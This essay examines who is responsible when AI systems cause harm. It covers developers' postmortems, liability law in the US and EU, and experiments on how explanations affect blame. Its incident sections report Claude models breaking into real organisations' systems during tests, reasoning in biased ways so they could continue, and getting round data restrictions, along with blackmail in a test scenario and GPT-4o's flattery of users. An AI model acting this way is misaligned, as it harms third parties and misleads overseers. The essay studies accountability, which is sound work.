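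Wilful ignorance is a particular danger because explanations raise the standard that developers have to meet. If a company is to blame only for faults it knows about, it has a reason not to look for them. The obvious remedy is to give companies a duty to investigate and blame them if they fail to.

A developer's duty to investigate its model needs limits, since testing could go on forever. It seems reasonable to expect more investigation when the possible harm is serious, when there have been warning signs, and when investigating would take little effort or money. A company doesn't need to trace the circuits of a chatbot for writing limericks, but if its model can use a computer unsupervised for a day, it should at least read some of the records of what the model did.

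### Too many responsible people

In *AI and Responsibility*, Kiener (2024) argues that AI harms leave an abundance of responsible people rather than a gap in responsibility. His main example is Bernard Williams's lorry driver, who runs over a child through no fault of his own. It would still be callous of the driver to say that the accident had nothing to do with him. The child's parents can ask him to explain what happened and what care he took, and he owes them an answer.

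Kiener thinks that people are answerable for a harm if they caused it and had a duty to guard against that kind of harm, even if they weren't at fault and couldn't have foreseen it. In one of his examples, a self-driving car speeds up because its software, which Carol designed, mistakes a gap in fog for a clear road. The car skids and crashes because Dan, the owner, has fitted tyres that save fuel but grip badly in the wet. Neither the software nor the tyres alone would have caused the crash, and Kiener holds that Carol and Dan must both answer for it. Testers, regulators and safety consultants may also have to answer for it.

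A defender of the gap can reply that Kiener addresses a different problem from Matthias and Sparrow, who worried that nobody would be to blame. Kiener allows that people who took proper care can escape blame by showing that they did. If everyone involved can show this, nobody is to blame for the harm, even though many people must answer for it. That seems right, and a good explanation might confirm that a particular accident was nobody's fault. But Kiener has shown that developers must still answer for harm their system causes, even if they didn't foresee what it would do.

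He also distinguishes answering for something, which means giving one's reasons for acting as one did, from giving an account of its causes. The company could explain how the chatbot came to mislead the woman in hospital by sending her a diagram of the joke feature, but she could still fairly ask why the company had thought the chatbot safe enough to release.

Causes matter when several companies are involved. Porter and colleagues describe AI as a severe case of the "problem of many hands", in which so many people influence an outcome that it is extremely hard to trace responsibility to any one of them. Kästner, Cordes and Zech (2024), in *Responsibility Attribution for AI-Mediated Damages with Mechanistic Interpretability*, treat interpretability as a tool for tracing it. Suppose one company trains a model, a second fine-tunes it on insecure code, and a third sells it as a medical adviser,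 which then tells a patient to take a dangerous dose. Investigators could replace the insecure code with secure code and see whether the bad advice stops. They could also delete the structures that the model had before fine-tuning, as Nadaf did, and see whether the bad advice still develops. If each change prevents the bad advice, the first two companies contributed jointly, like Carol and Dan.

Looking inside the model is most useful when one cause hides another. Suppose the third company had also given the adviser an outdated dosage table, which would have led to the same bad advice if the model had not already been misaligned. Fixing only the table or only the model would not change the advice, because the other fault would still produce it. Investigators would have to trace the actual run to find out that the model never used the table. Kiener thinks that someone whose mistake was only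 an unused backup cause is not answerable for the harm, though the company should still fix its table.

None of this would show what the three companies knew. The first may have warned its customers against this kind of fine-tuning, and the second may have ignored the warning, but evidence of that is more likely to be in their emails than in the model's activations.

### OpenAI on flattery

Companies have begun to publish their own explanations when their models misbehave. They usually know more than anyone else about what happened, but they also have an interest in how it is explained.

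In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, and the model became excessively agreeable, praising users' bad ideas and encouraging their anger. OpenAI began to withdraw the update three days later. In a fuller account that May, it explained that it had added a training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and that this and other changes had together weakened the main reward, which had been keeping flattery in check.

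OpenAI admitted that some of its expert testers had said before the launch that the model's behaviour felt slightly off. None of the tests it used to approve a release specifically measured flattery, but its other tests and a trial with users had gone well. It launched the update anyway, and later called this the wrong decision. The admission about the testers is more damaging than the account of the rewards, because the effect of combining several rewards may have been hard to predict, but the testers' doubts were a warning the company could have investigated before launching.

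The account did not identify the people who decided to go ahead. The users who pressed the thumbs-up button also helped cause the behaviour, but they had no reason to think they were training the model to flatter and no duty to prevent it.

### xAI on Grok's antisemitic posts

In July 2025 xAI's chatbot Grok posted antisemitic messages on the social network X and praised Hitler. xAI apologised and blamed an update to the software that gave Grok its instructions, which it said was independent of the underlying language model. For about 16 hours, Grok had been working under old instructions that told it, among other things, not to be afraid of offending people and to match the tone of the posts it was answering. xAI had identified the harmful lines by changing the instructions and watching the results.

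xAI's experiments may well have shown that the instructions made a difference, but because they changed only the instructions, they couldn't show whether the model also contributed. To learn that, xAI would have had to give the same instructions to a differently trained model. If a newspaper editor told a columnist to be blunt and match the readers' tone, and got back a column praising Hitler, he would wonder about the columnist as well as the instructions. By describing the fault as independent of the model, xAI admitted a mistake in its software but left out the possible responsibility of the people who had trained Grok.

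xAI had also had a warning. In May 2025, Grok had started bringing up claims of "white genocide" in South Africa in unrelated conversations. xAI blamed an unauthorised change to its instructions, and promised stricter reviews of such changes and a team to monitor Grok around the clock. After that, xAI could hardly treat the danger of a bad instruction as unforeseeable. The July explanation therefore counts against the company more than the same explanation would have done in April.

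### Anthropic on its cybersecurity tests

Anthropic's account of a series of incidents in 2026 changed considerably as its researchers learned more. During tests of their hacking ability, several Claude models had broken into the systems of real organisations. The models had been told they were in a simulation with no internet access, but somebody's mistake in setting up the test environment had given them access.

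In *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (30 July 2026), Anthropic described the incidents as "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure". A harness is the software that surrounds a model during a test. By Anthropic's account, the models had mostly acted on an arguably reasonable false belief. Anthropic said that both it and its partner Irregular, which had supplied the environment, could have checked the connections and records more carefully. It added that it was approaching the repairs "as if the responsibility were ours alone".

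The words "as if" make that statement a promise about future work, not an admission of blame. Anthropic was following the practice of the blameless postmortem, in which engineers investigate a failure without blaming individuals, so that people will speak openly about what went wrong. This is a good way to find causes, but it doesn't determine who is to blame, so an outsider should not take the absence of names to mean that nobody was.

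In *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, published on 31 August 2026, the company also blamed the models' motivated reasoning and their willingness to do harm to complete a narrow task. In September, Anthropic published a longer study, *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, which withdrew part of the July explanation. The researchers admitted that they had relied too heavily on what the models wrote about their own beliefs. They had since rerun one model, Claude Mythos 5, from points partway through its incident and changed the evidence it saw. When they made it clearer that the systems were real, the model acknowledged more risk of real harm but behaved much as before, stopping only when the evidence was unambiguous.

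In one simulated situation, Mythos 5 did something severely harmful in 82% of 150 runs. Two newer models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1, did so in 31% and 33% of runs in the same situation. xAI's account lacked this kind of comparison. The difference suggests that Mythos 5's training affected its behaviour, although Anthropic warns that the simulation was designed to draw out bad behaviour and that the models correctly thought it was not real.

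In its September explanation, Anthropic still calls the misconfiguration the immediate cause, but now also faults the models for recklessness and for biased reasoning, meaning that they read the evidence in whatever way allowed them to continue. This moves responsibility towards Anthropic, because Irregular supplied the environment but Anthropic trained the models. Similarly, if a dog bites a visitor after a kennel firm leaves the gate open, the owner can blame the firm, but if he then admits that the dog has always been inclined to bite, the visitor has a reason to ask how he raised it.

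Some of that responsibility can be traced to a choice that the study identifies. Anthropic trained two versions of Mythos 5, one of which had practised on tasks that could not be completed legitimately and earned a reward only by accepting failure. The version trained without these tasks did slightly worse on safety tests, but within the range of variation that the company was used to, and employees found it much more usable. There was also weak evidence that the tasks made the model lazy. Anthropic released the version trained without them, and now considers leaving them out a mistake based on imperfect information.

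This partly excuses Anthropic. On the evidence it had, the difference in safety was small, and it could not have known how the model would behave in a misconfigured test environment. But it had already seen milder recklessness and biased reasoning in earlier models, and it chose usability over training meant to teach a model when to stop. In the study's words, "we" settled on the second version. Porter and colleagues treat an institution's moral agency as reducible to that of its members, so on their view one can still ask which members made the decision and what the others advised.

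The dates also bear on the duty to investigate. Anthropic began to search its records two days after OpenAI disclosed, on 21 July, that its own models had escaped from a test. Anthropic found the three incidents within about a day, although the earliest dated from April. None of the affected organisations had noticed. Anthropic could have done the same search in May, though the search missed a fourth incident, from January, which the company found only in August. Anthropic has since agreed to let METR, an independent evaluator, investigate with access to its records and staff, which should help with questions that a company is badly placed to answer about itself.

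Anthropic's researchers now know that even the newer models sometimes behave recklessly in such tests, and they have added similar situations to their pre-release checks. In October, Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) described further, much less serious cases, such as models submitting sensitive forms on real websites and getting round restrictions on data. If a later model does serious harm in one of these ways, Anthropic will not be able to say again that it had no warning.

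### What developers cannot control

A defender of the responsibility gap could point out that Anthropic never found a single root cause. Biased reasoning did not become more common during training, so training didn't seem to be rewarding it directly, and the researchers still don't know why Mythos 5 was so much worse than other models. If a company with full access to a model can't explain its character, it may seem unfair to say the company controlled it.

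There is other evidence that developers' control is limited. *Why Do Naive SFT Filters For Safety Properties Fail?* (Engels and Nanda, 2026) examines unwanted traits that Google's Gemini models acquire when they learn from example answers. Removing the examples that show the trait is the natural remedy, but it often works surprisingly badly. For blackmail in an artificial test scenario, removing certain small sets of prompts made no difference, whereas having another model write the answers to the same prompts eliminated the behaviour. The researchers do not know exactly which data, or what about the data, passes such traits on.

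The results of adding good examples are also mixed. In OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?*, researchers trained a model partway through its training on documents about either well-behaved or badly behaved AIs. The choice of documents made little difference in realistic tests of chat and independent work. Anthropic had more success with documents and stories in Kutasov and colleagues' blackmail experiments, so whether the method works may depend on the model or the rest of its training.

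*Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) describes a similar situation at Anthropic. Training meant to shape Claude's character often works only in a narrow range of situations. The interpretability team has moved away from its original aim of fully understanding how models work, and now does more to trace the causes of particular incidents. Models are also getting better at solving problems without writing down their reasoning, so developers may learn less from reading it. Companies will therefore probably continue to explain some failures only after they happen.

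So Matthias was partly right, because developers can't choose a model's dispositions the way an engineer chooses the length of a bolt. It would be unfair to blame them for every bad answer as though they had written it. But they have much more control over what they do with the model. They decide whether to release it, which tools to give it and whether anyone watches while it uses them, and none of these decisions requires a complete explanation of its behaviour.

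Sparrow's programmers would say that they had warned the army and that the risk was the army's to accept. This is a fair reply to the army but a poor one to the soldiers who were trying to surrender, because nobody had asked them to accept the risk. The woman with the bucket may have seen a warning under the chatbot's answer that it could make mistakes, but she could not have known which mistakes the company had looked for. If the company knew that it could not predict how its chatbot would answer questions about poisonous fumes, it had good reason to test those answers first or to send such questions to a poison control centre.

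## How liability law treats explanations of what an AI did

The woman in the bucket case may care more about who will pay her hospital bill than about blame. She will have to sue the company, because the chatbot owns nothing and is not a legal person. Her lawyer can argue that the company was careless (negligence) or that its product was defective (strict product liability). Under strict liability, the company can lose even if it took all reasonable care.

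### What a claimant has to prove

To win a negligence claim against a company, an injured person must prove that the company owed them a duty of care, that it breached the duty by being less careful than a reasonable company would have been, that the breach caused the injury, and that this kind of injury was foreseeable. In its *Complaint* (2026) against OpenAI, the Florida Attorney General's office alleges that the company had a duty to take care in designing and selling ChatGPT, that it breached the duty through unsafe design, inadequate testing and a failure to warn, and that mental harm, violence and death were the foreseeable results.

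Under strict product liability, a claimant must prove a defect, an injury and a causal link between them. To decide whether a product was defective, American courts often ask whether it was less safe than an ordinary customer would expect, or whether the risks of its design outweighed the benefits. Mechanistic explanations of a model's behaviour help with some of these elements more than others.

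| Element | Explanation by features or circuits | Explanation by training data |
|---|---|---|
| Duty (negligence) | Helps neither side | Helps neither side |
| Breach (negligence) | Helps the claimant if a routine check would have found the feature | Helps the claimant if the choice of data was careless, and the company if the data looked harmless |
| Foreseeable harm (negligence) | Helps the company if the mechanism was a surprise, but only if the harm was a surprise too | Helps the claimant if similar data had caused trouble before |
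| Defect (strict liability) | Helps the claimant if suppressing the feature makes answers safer at little cost | Helps the claimant if better data would have made a safer product |
| Causation (both) | Helps the claimant if removing the feature restores the warning, and the company if it doesn't | Helps the claimant if retraining without the data restores the warning, and the company if it doesn't |
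| Damage (both) | Helps neither side | Helps neither side |

Steering experiments alone won't prove causation in negligence. If researchers suppress a chatbot's internal "joke" feature and it then gives a warning, they have shown that the feature affected the answer. But the claimant accuses the company of choosing bad data or skipping a test, so she has to show that taking more care over either would have prevented the answer.

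She also has to show that the answer led to her injury. If she had poured both products into the bucket before she asked, the company didn't cause the fumes, however bad the answer was. What happened inside the model is irrelevant to this question. Causation is likely to be much harder to prove when a chatbot has talked with somebody who later killed himself, because the company can point to other problems in his life.

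### Blaming the chatbot

Air Canada came close to arguing that its chatbot was responsible rather than the airline. In November 2022 Jake Moffatt, whose grandmother had just died, asked the chatbot about reduced fares for bereaved passengers. It answered that passengers could travel first and apply for the reduction within 90 days of the ticket's issue. The answer linked to a page with the airline's actual policy, which did not allow applications after travel. Air Canada refused Moffatt a refund.

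According to the Civil Resolution Tribunal's decision in *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), the airline argued that it was not liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot, but did not explain why. The tribunal took this to imply that the chatbot was "a separate legal entity that is responsible for its own actions", which it called "a remarkable submission". It held that the chatbot was just part of the website and that Air Canada had not taken reasonable care to make it accurate. It ordered the airline to pay C$812.02, including interest and fees.

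Air Canada did not tell the tribunal what sort of chatbot it used, and the tribunal decided the case without that information. An explanation might have helped the airline if it had shown that the chatbot was carefully tested and the fault was very rare. Showing that the chatbot was an agent in its own right would not have helped, since employers are normally liable for what their employees do wrong at work. The decision comes from a small-claims tribunal and does not bind other courts, but a passenger given the same advice by a ticket clerk would expect the same result.

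California has since banned the defence. Under section 1714.46 of its Civil Code, which began as bill AB 316 and took effect on 1 January 2026, a defendant who "developed, modified, or used" an AI system may not argue that the AI "autonomously caused the harm" (FindLaw, *California Code, Civil Code*). The ban was a precaution. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 316 (Krell)* (2025) reported no known case of a defendant succeeding with such an argument, and cited Air Canada's as an example of a failed attempt.

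Two business groups, TechNet and the California Chamber of Commerce, worried that courts would exclude all evidence about how an AI system behaved. The final text allows defendants to present evidence about causation, foreseeability, and other people's fault. The claimant still has to prove every element of her case.

So the company in the bucket case could not use the joke feature to shift liability to the chatbot, but it could use the same research to argue that nobody could have foreseen the answer. Courts may find the two arguments hard to separate, because "the model developed this behaviour unpredictably" could be either. A sensible way to tell them apart is to ask whether the argument is about the company's own conduct. An argument that no test available at the time would have revealed the fault is about what the company could have done, and California still allows it.

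### The European directive

*Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) will soon make it easier for claimants in the European Union to win without an internal explanation of what an AI did. As corrected in May 2026, it applies to products that companies put on the market after 8 December 2026, and member states have until 9 December to bring their own laws into line. Older products stay under the 1985 directive it replaces, but a substantially modified product counts as new, and a software update can be a substantial modification. A chatbot from 2025 could therefore come under the new rules after a major update.

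The directive counts software as a product, and its preamble treats the provider of an AI system as a manufacturer. People can claim for physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, property damage, and loss of data not used for work. They can't claim for purely financial loss, so Moffatt could not have used the directive to recover an air fare.

A product is defective if it lacks the safety that the public has a right to expect. A company can't make a dangerous product acceptable by warning people of its dangers. According to the preamble, a manufacturer who designs a product able to develop unexpected behaviour "should remain liable" for the harm it causes. So a company whose model became broadly malicious after training on insecure code could not defend itself merely by saying it did not expect this.

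The claimant normally has to prove the defect, the damage and the causal link between them. But if she presents enough evidence to make her claim plausible, the company must disclose the relevant evidence it holds, and the court can require it to present that evidence in a form she can understand. Judges can protect trade secrets and must keep disclosure proportionate. If the company fails to disclose, the court presumes that the product was defective.

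If the case is so technical that proof is still excessively difficult after disclosure, the claimant has to show only that a defect is likely, or that it is a likely cause of her injury. The court then presumes what she has shown to be likely. The preamble to the European Union law gives the example of a claimant who would otherwise have to explain an AI system's inner workings. The company can try to rebut the presumption, and may want a mechanistic explanation of its own to do so.

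The company also escapes liability if it proves that nobody could have discovered the defect, given the most advanced knowledge accessible while the product was on sale or under its control. The test doesn't depend on what the company's own staff knew. The directive defines a defect by a lack of safety, which suggests that the defect in the bucket case is the dangerous answer and not the feature behind it. If ordinary test questions would have revealed that answer, the defence would fail even if nobody could have found the feature. Member states may keep or introduce rules that remove this defence.

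Its lawyers might do better to argue that the answer was not a product. The preamble excludes information, such as the content of an e-book. In 2021 the EU's Court of Justice drew a similar distinction under the old directive, after an Austrian newspaper told readers to leave grated horseradish on their skin for hours instead of minutes. The court held that the bad advice did not make the newspaper a defective product. A chatbot differs from a newspaper because its software composes the advice while it runs, and according to the preamble, software can cause damage through its execution. That seems a good reason to treat the bucket answer as a fault in the software, but courts have not yet decided the question.

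An internal explanation may matter more when two companies have worked on the same model. A company that substantially modifies another company's model becomes a manufacturer too, unless it proves that the defect lay in a part its changes did not affect. If it fine-tunes a model on insecure code and the model then tells a patient to take a dangerous dose, the company could hardly claim that its changes had not affected the relevant part, even if the behaviour also depends on what the model had learned before. If both companies are liable, the patient can recover the full amount from either, and the companies can argue later about who should bear the cost.

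### The American chatbot suits

American courts have also had to decide whether a chatbot's words are part of a product. In October 2024 Megan Garcia sued Character Technologies, which runs role-playing chatbots, after her 14-year-old son killed himself. She alleged the company had designed the app in ways that endangered children. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida allowed most of her claims to continue. The judge treated the app as a product for claims about defects in its design, such as a failure to check users' ages, but not for claims about the ideas its characters expressed. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, so no jury decided whether the allegations were true.

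The distinction between design and expression is hard to apply to language models, because a model's words come from weights that its developer trained. A claimant might use a mechanistic explanation to argue that a harmful answer was a matter of design, but every answer has causes inside the model, so the same argument would apply to everything a chatbot writes. She would have a stronger case with a more specific finding, for instance that the company's training rewarded the model for agreeing with users and that this made it agree with suicidal users.

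Many of the pending allegations concern choices that a court can assess without looking inside the model. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* describes *Raine v. OpenAI*, which the parents of 16-year-old Adam Raine filed in August 2025. They allege that OpenAI already had technology that blocked requests for copyrighted material and chose not to use it for conversations about self-harm. If true, this suggests a safer design was available. The Raines also argue that ChatGPT was less safe than an ordinary customer would expect, according to *AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots* (2026).

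In February 2026 a San Francisco court coordinated twelve cases against OpenAI. The National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026) summarises the allegations, which include reinforcing delusions and telling people how to harm themselves. In August a judge was still appointing the claimants' lead lawyers. KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight to a San Francisco Courtroom* treats it as an open question whether the law can hold the company responsible.

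The suits that eight states filed on 14 October 2026 depend more on what OpenAI knew than on how its model works. According to Xinhua's *8 U.S. states sue OpenAI over alleged ChatGPT safety risks* (2026), the states allege that the company made ChatGPT overly agreeable so that people would trust it and use it for longer, and that it misled them about ChatGPT's safety without adequately disclosing known risks. The states are suing under consumer protection laws. To prove deception, they need to compare what the company told the public with what it knew, so an old email about a failed safety test could help them more than a new diagram of the model's circuits. OpenAI replies that it has introduced parental controls, break reminders and other age-appropriate protections.

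OpenAI's account of the April 2025 update that made GPT-4o flatter users could help either side. A lawyer for OpenAI could cite the misjudged training rewards to rebut the allegation that the company made the model agreeable on purpose. A lawyer for the states could reply that OpenAI released the update despite its testers' doubts, which is good evidence of carelessness.

But an explanation of one version of a model may not apply to another. Adam Raine died about two weeks before OpenAI released that update, so the company's account of it does not explain what ChatGPT told him. His parents would need evidence about the versions he used.

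OpenAI has also disputed foreseeability. A woman is suing the company over the April 2025 mass shooting at Florida State University, alleging that ChatGPT encouraged it. Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes* reports the company's response that it could not have known what the gunman was planning and had no duty to warn anybody. Records of his conversations would be the obvious evidence of what the company could have known. A feature in the model that represented violent intent would also be relevant, but only if the company had been monitoring it or should have been, because the model may have represented his plan without anybody at the company knowing.

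### The bucket claim with and without an explanation

Suppose the company released its chatbot in 2027, and it gives the dangerous answer once in every 50 times that somebody asks the woman's question. She sues for negligence in California. She has the transcript of her conversation, and the company's emails show that a manager cut the safety review short. She must still prove that the full review would probably have prevented her injury. If the reviewers would have asked this question 20 times, their chance of seeing the bad answer at least once was

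1 − 0.98²⁰ ≈ 33%.

A civil court needs to be more than 50% sure, so she would probably lose on causation. If they would have asked it 200 times, the chance rises to about 98%, and she would probably win, provided the company would have fixed the fault before release.

Now suppose researchers find the joke feature and trace it to the humour forum. When they retrain the chatbot without the forum, it always gives a warning. This proves that including the forum caused the answer, which the woman could not prove before. But it doesn't show that including the forum was careless. The company can reply that it also included thousands of serious safety leaflets, and that nobody expected a few hundred jokes to outweigh them.

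The researchers may also find that the feature is active every time somebody asks the question, including the 49 times out of 50 when the chatbot gives a warning. Looking inside the model once would then have revealed more than asking the question 20 times. This helps the woman if careful companies were already making such checks in 2027, but not much if the method was new or reviewers would have had to know which feature to look for.

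If she lived in Vienna and sued under the directive, she could rely mainly on the transcript and would not need to mention the manager, the forum or the feature. The public has a right to expect that a chatbot won't recommend poisonous mixtures, even one time in 50. Poisonous fumes are the typical result of such advice, so once the court accepts that the product was defective, it should presume the causal link.

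An explanation would help the company more here, but only if it revealed something unexpected, for example that a browser extension she had installed had changed her question before it reached the chatbot. The joke feature would not be a defence, because 200 test questions would probably have exposed the danger. In both places, the court could reduce her compensation if she had ignored a clear warning on the bottle.

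### Why a company might prefer not to know

Internal investigations create evidence that claimants can use. If engineers write a report on the joke feature and the company leaves the chatbot unchanged, the next injured customer's lawyer can use the report to prove that the company knew of the danger. Florida's *Attorney General James Uthmeier Files First-in-the-Nation State-Led Lawsuit Against OpenAI* accuses OpenAI of suppressing internal safety warnings, which is easier to prove if employees put their warnings in writing. Anthropic's published study of its cybersecurity incidents identifies a training decision that the company now considers a mistake, and a lawyer for one of the organisations that its models broke into could use that admission as strong evidence.

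Whether a company saves money by investigating depends partly on how well it can repair the faults it finds. Suppose a fault would injure 100 people, and 30 of them would win negligence claims without an internal report, while 90% of those injured would win with one. If the investigation leads to a repair that prevents 90 injuries, the company pays 9 claims instead of 30. If the repair prevents only 50, the company pays 45 claims and would have saved money by not investigating. Engels and Nanda's trouble with filtering unwanted traits out of Gemini shows that developers can't count on a repair working.

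If strict liability lets all 100 injured people win whether or not the company knew about the fault, the report doesn't increase the damages the company owes, and a repair that prevents 50 injuries halves them. This may be the best argument for strict liability for AI products, because it gives companies a reason to look for faults even when they aren't sure they can fix them. The incentive to stay ignorant is probably stronger in the United States, where courts are still deciding which claims about chatbots fall under product liability.

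Negligence law holds a company liable for what it should have known as well as for what it knew. Florida's consumer protection law similarly allows a penalty of up to $10,000 for each wilful violation, and a violation is wilful if the company "knew or should have known" that its conduct was unfair or deceptive. The California Senate committee expected the threat of liability to encourage testing, and a company that tests thoroughly also has records to show that it took care.

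Under the directive's disclosure rules, a court can require a company to compile and organise evidence it already has, but the rules do not clearly oblige the company to run new experiments on its model. A company that never looked for the joke feature would therefore have no report on it to disclose. The preamble partly closes this gap for basic records by calling for a presumption of defect when a product lacks the legally required means of logging its operation. It does not extend this presumption to missing research on features or circuits.

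Companies also worry that repairing a product will look like an admission. Under the directive, a safer update does not by itself prove that the earlier version was defective. American federal courts generally won't let a claimant use a later repair to prove negligence or a defect, but most will let her use the investigation that led to it. Companies can sometimes keep an investigation confidential by having their lawyers direct it, but then other developers can't learn from the findings.

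The incentive not to investigate an AI's behaviour is strongest just after an accident, because the investigation can't prevent that injury but its findings may help the injured person win a lawsuit. American aviation law deals with a similar problem by barring claimants from using the National Transportation Safety Board's accident reports as evidence in suits for damages, while letting them use the facts its investigators collect. Lawmakers could protect reports on AI accidents in the same way and still give injured people access to the logs and test results.

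## How mechanistic explanations change people's judgements of blame

If the woman in the bucket case sued the company in California, a jury might hear about the joke feature. The closest evidence on how this would affect jurors comes from experiments on how people judge human wrongdoers after learning what caused their behaviour, and from newer experiments on robots and AI systems.

These experiments measure how people react to explanations, which may differ from how they should react. If people become more lenient after reading an explanation, it matters whether they learned something about what the wrongdoer knew or could control, or only that the act had causes.

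### Brain chemistry and bad childhoods

Monterosso, Royzman and Schwartz (2005), in *Explaining Away Responsibility*, gave college students and suburban residents short stories about people who had behaved badly. Each story mentioned a possible cause, either physiological, such as a chemical imbalance, or experiential, such as abusive parents. The researchers also varied how consistently the cause led to the behaviour and how easily the threat of punishment could deter it.

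Readers excused people more when the cause was physiological. They were also more likely to call the behaviour "automatic" and less likely to think willpower or character had anything to do with it. Schwartz (2021), who co-wrote the study, recalls in *Idea Technology and Ideology* that readers excused people more for a brain condition weakly linked to violence than for severe childhood abuse strongly linked to it. In follow-up interviews, readers talked as though the brain condition had pushed the real person aside. They thought abuse had twisted the man himself, but that he could still have decided at the last moment not to hurt anyone.

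Schwartz and his colleagues call this way of thinking naïve dualism, because it treats a person's intentions and brain as rival causes. Schwartz thinks readers should have asked how strongly the condition was linked to violence. A condition excuses very little if 10% of the people who have it become violent, and more if 80% do.

Asking how strongly a cause is linked to behaviour is better than asking whether the cause was in the brain, but it can also mislead. If a bonus scheme leads 80% of a bank's salesmen to lie to customers, the link is strong, but the salesmen know they are lying and could stop.

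Readers paid some attention to control. They considered whether punishment could have deterred the behaviour when its cause was physiological, but not when its cause was experience. A phrase like "chemical imbalance" may also reasonably suggest a loss of control that "abusive parents" does not. Some of the leniency may therefore have come from a sensible guess about the person's condition rather than confusion about brains.

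In 2007 Eddy Nahmias and colleagues asked people to imagine creatures whose every decision scientists could trace to earlier causes. Some people read that the causes were chemical reactions and neural processes, and others that they were thoughts, desires and plans. The two descriptions were equally deterministic, but the second group was more willing to call the creatures free and responsible. Nahmias takes this to mean that determinism alone worries people much less than bypassing, the idea that a creature's thoughts and desires play no part in causing what it does.

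In later work, he found that many people who deny responsibility in a deterministic world misread determinism as meaning that people's decisions make no difference. This is a correlation, so the causation might run the other way. Someone who already feels that nobody in such a world is responsible may agree with almost any bleak statement about it. The 2007 comparison is harder to dismiss, because only the words used to describe the causes differed. If people react to AI models in the same way, "a circuit produced the answer" will sound like more of an excuse than "the model believed the mixture was safe", even if both describe the same event.

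### Judges and mock jurors

In *The double-edged sword*, Aspinwall, Brown and Tabery (2012) gave 181 American state trial judges an invented case based on a real one. According to Stanford Law School's *How Genetic Explanations for Violent Behavior Influence Criminal Sentencing*, all the judges read about a violent crime and were told that the defendant was a psychopath, and half also read evidence that his psychopathy had a genetic cause. Judges who saw the genetic evidence sentenced him to 12.83 years on average, compared with 13.93 years for the others. They were also more likely to list at least one mitigating factor (47.8% compared with 29.7%).

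The evidence reduced the sentence by about 8%, but it was far from persuading judges that the man was not to blame, and 86.7% of them also listed aggravating factors. Even this small reduction is hard to justify, since both groups knew that he was a psychopath, and a genetic cause would not by itself make him less able to control himself. But some judges may have taken the evidence as a sign that his condition was more severe than they would otherwise have assumed.

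The original investigators later reanalysed the data at another researcher's request and found no effect of the genetic evidence on the female judges' sentences or written reasons. Most of the judges were men, so the comparison included few women and doesn't establish that women react differently.

Defence lawyers commonly fear that evidence of an abnormal brain might make a defendant seem less to blame but also more dangerous, and so lead to a longer sentence. Allen, Vold and colleagues (2019), in *Reconciling the opposing effects of neurobiological evidence on criminal sentencing judgments*, suspected that earlier experiments had missed this because they measured only prison sentences. They asked 330 Americans to sentence a man for sexual assault. Participants could give him up to four years in prison and up to four more in a hospital that he could not leave.

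Some participants read that he was mentally healthy. Others read that psychologists had diagnosed an impulse control disorder, or that neurologists had found a large tumour in the part of his brain that controls impulses. The treatment had either worked or failed. The last column is the sum of the two average terms.

| What participants read | Prison (years) | Hospital (years) | Total (years) |
|---|---|---|---|
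| No disorder | 2.49 | 0.46 | 2.95 |
| Psychological disorder, therapy worked | 1.39 | 1.27 | 2.66 |
| Psychological disorder, therapy failed | 1.91 | 2.02 | 3.93 |
| Tumour, surgeons removed it | 0.69 | 1.39 | 2.08 |
| Tumour, surgeons could not remove it | 1.21 | 2.59 | 3.80 |

Participants gave the man a shorter prison term and a longer hospital term when he had a tumour than when he had the psychological diagnosis. They blamed a man with an inoperable tumour less than a healthy man and gave him less than half the prison time, but they still did not want him released. His prison and hospital terms together were almost a year longer than the healthy man's.

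Allen and colleagues expected fear to explain the longer hospital terms, but participants did not find the man with the tumour more frightening. On a scale from 1 to 7, they rated him less dangerous than the man with the psychological disorder if treatment had worked (4.3 against 5.1), and about equally dangerous if it had failed (6.2 against 6.1). The researchers suggest that people may instead have felt obliged to give him medical care. Fear does appear in other experiments, such as one they cite by Berryessa, in which potential jurors who read about a defendant's biological risk factors thought him less responsible but more likely to offend again.

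Participants who read about the tumour thought the man had been less able to stop himself, and if they were right, he deserved less blame. The Virginia schoolteacher's doctors had reasoned in much the same way. A tumour is also more than a diagnosis in different words, because it is a growth that invades a person who may have been decent before. The participants' judgements therefore don't show that they were swayed merely by the appeal of neuroscience.

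How people use neuroscientific evidence also depends on what they think prison is for. In *The effect of neuroscientific evidence on sentencing depends on how one conceives*, Perricone, Baskin-Sommers and Ahn (2022) told 784 people to assume a particular purpose for imprisonment, then asked them for a sentence before and after they read neuroscientific evidence about the defendant. People told to assume that the main purpose was retribution shortened their sentences significantly. This may be one reason experiments in this field often disagree. In two other experiments, with 1,161 mock jurors in total, images of a psychopathic defendant's brain did not affect his sentence, and the researchers twice failed to replicate earlier findings that neuroscientific explanations make jurors more lenient.

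### Doubts about free will in general

Greene and Cohen's prediction that neuroscience will weaken people's belief in retribution is about a broader kind of explanation, one that applies to everybody. In 2014 Azim Shariff and colleagues reported four experiments that seemed to support it. *Does Watching a Play about the Teenage Brain Affect Attitudes toward Young Offenders?* (Blakey, 2017) describes one in which people who had read a short passage explaining behaviour in terms of the brain and rejecting free will gave a man who had beaten somebody to death about half the sentence that other people gave him. In another, students recommended shorter sentences after a term of introductory neuroscience than before it, while a term of geography made no difference. Greene told New Hampshire Public Radio (2014) that the research indicated that a scientific understanding of human nature affects moral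 and legal judgements.

Monroe, Brady and Malle (2016) could not repeat the result. Blakey reports that they tried to undermine belief in free will in several ways, including stories about a supercomputer that predicts every decision, and tested several offences, from nude sunbathing to selling drugs. Participants came to doubt free will in general, but still thought the particular offender had acted freely and blamed him as much as before. When Monroe and colleagues instead changed how much capacity for choice the offender seemed to have, blame changed a great deal.

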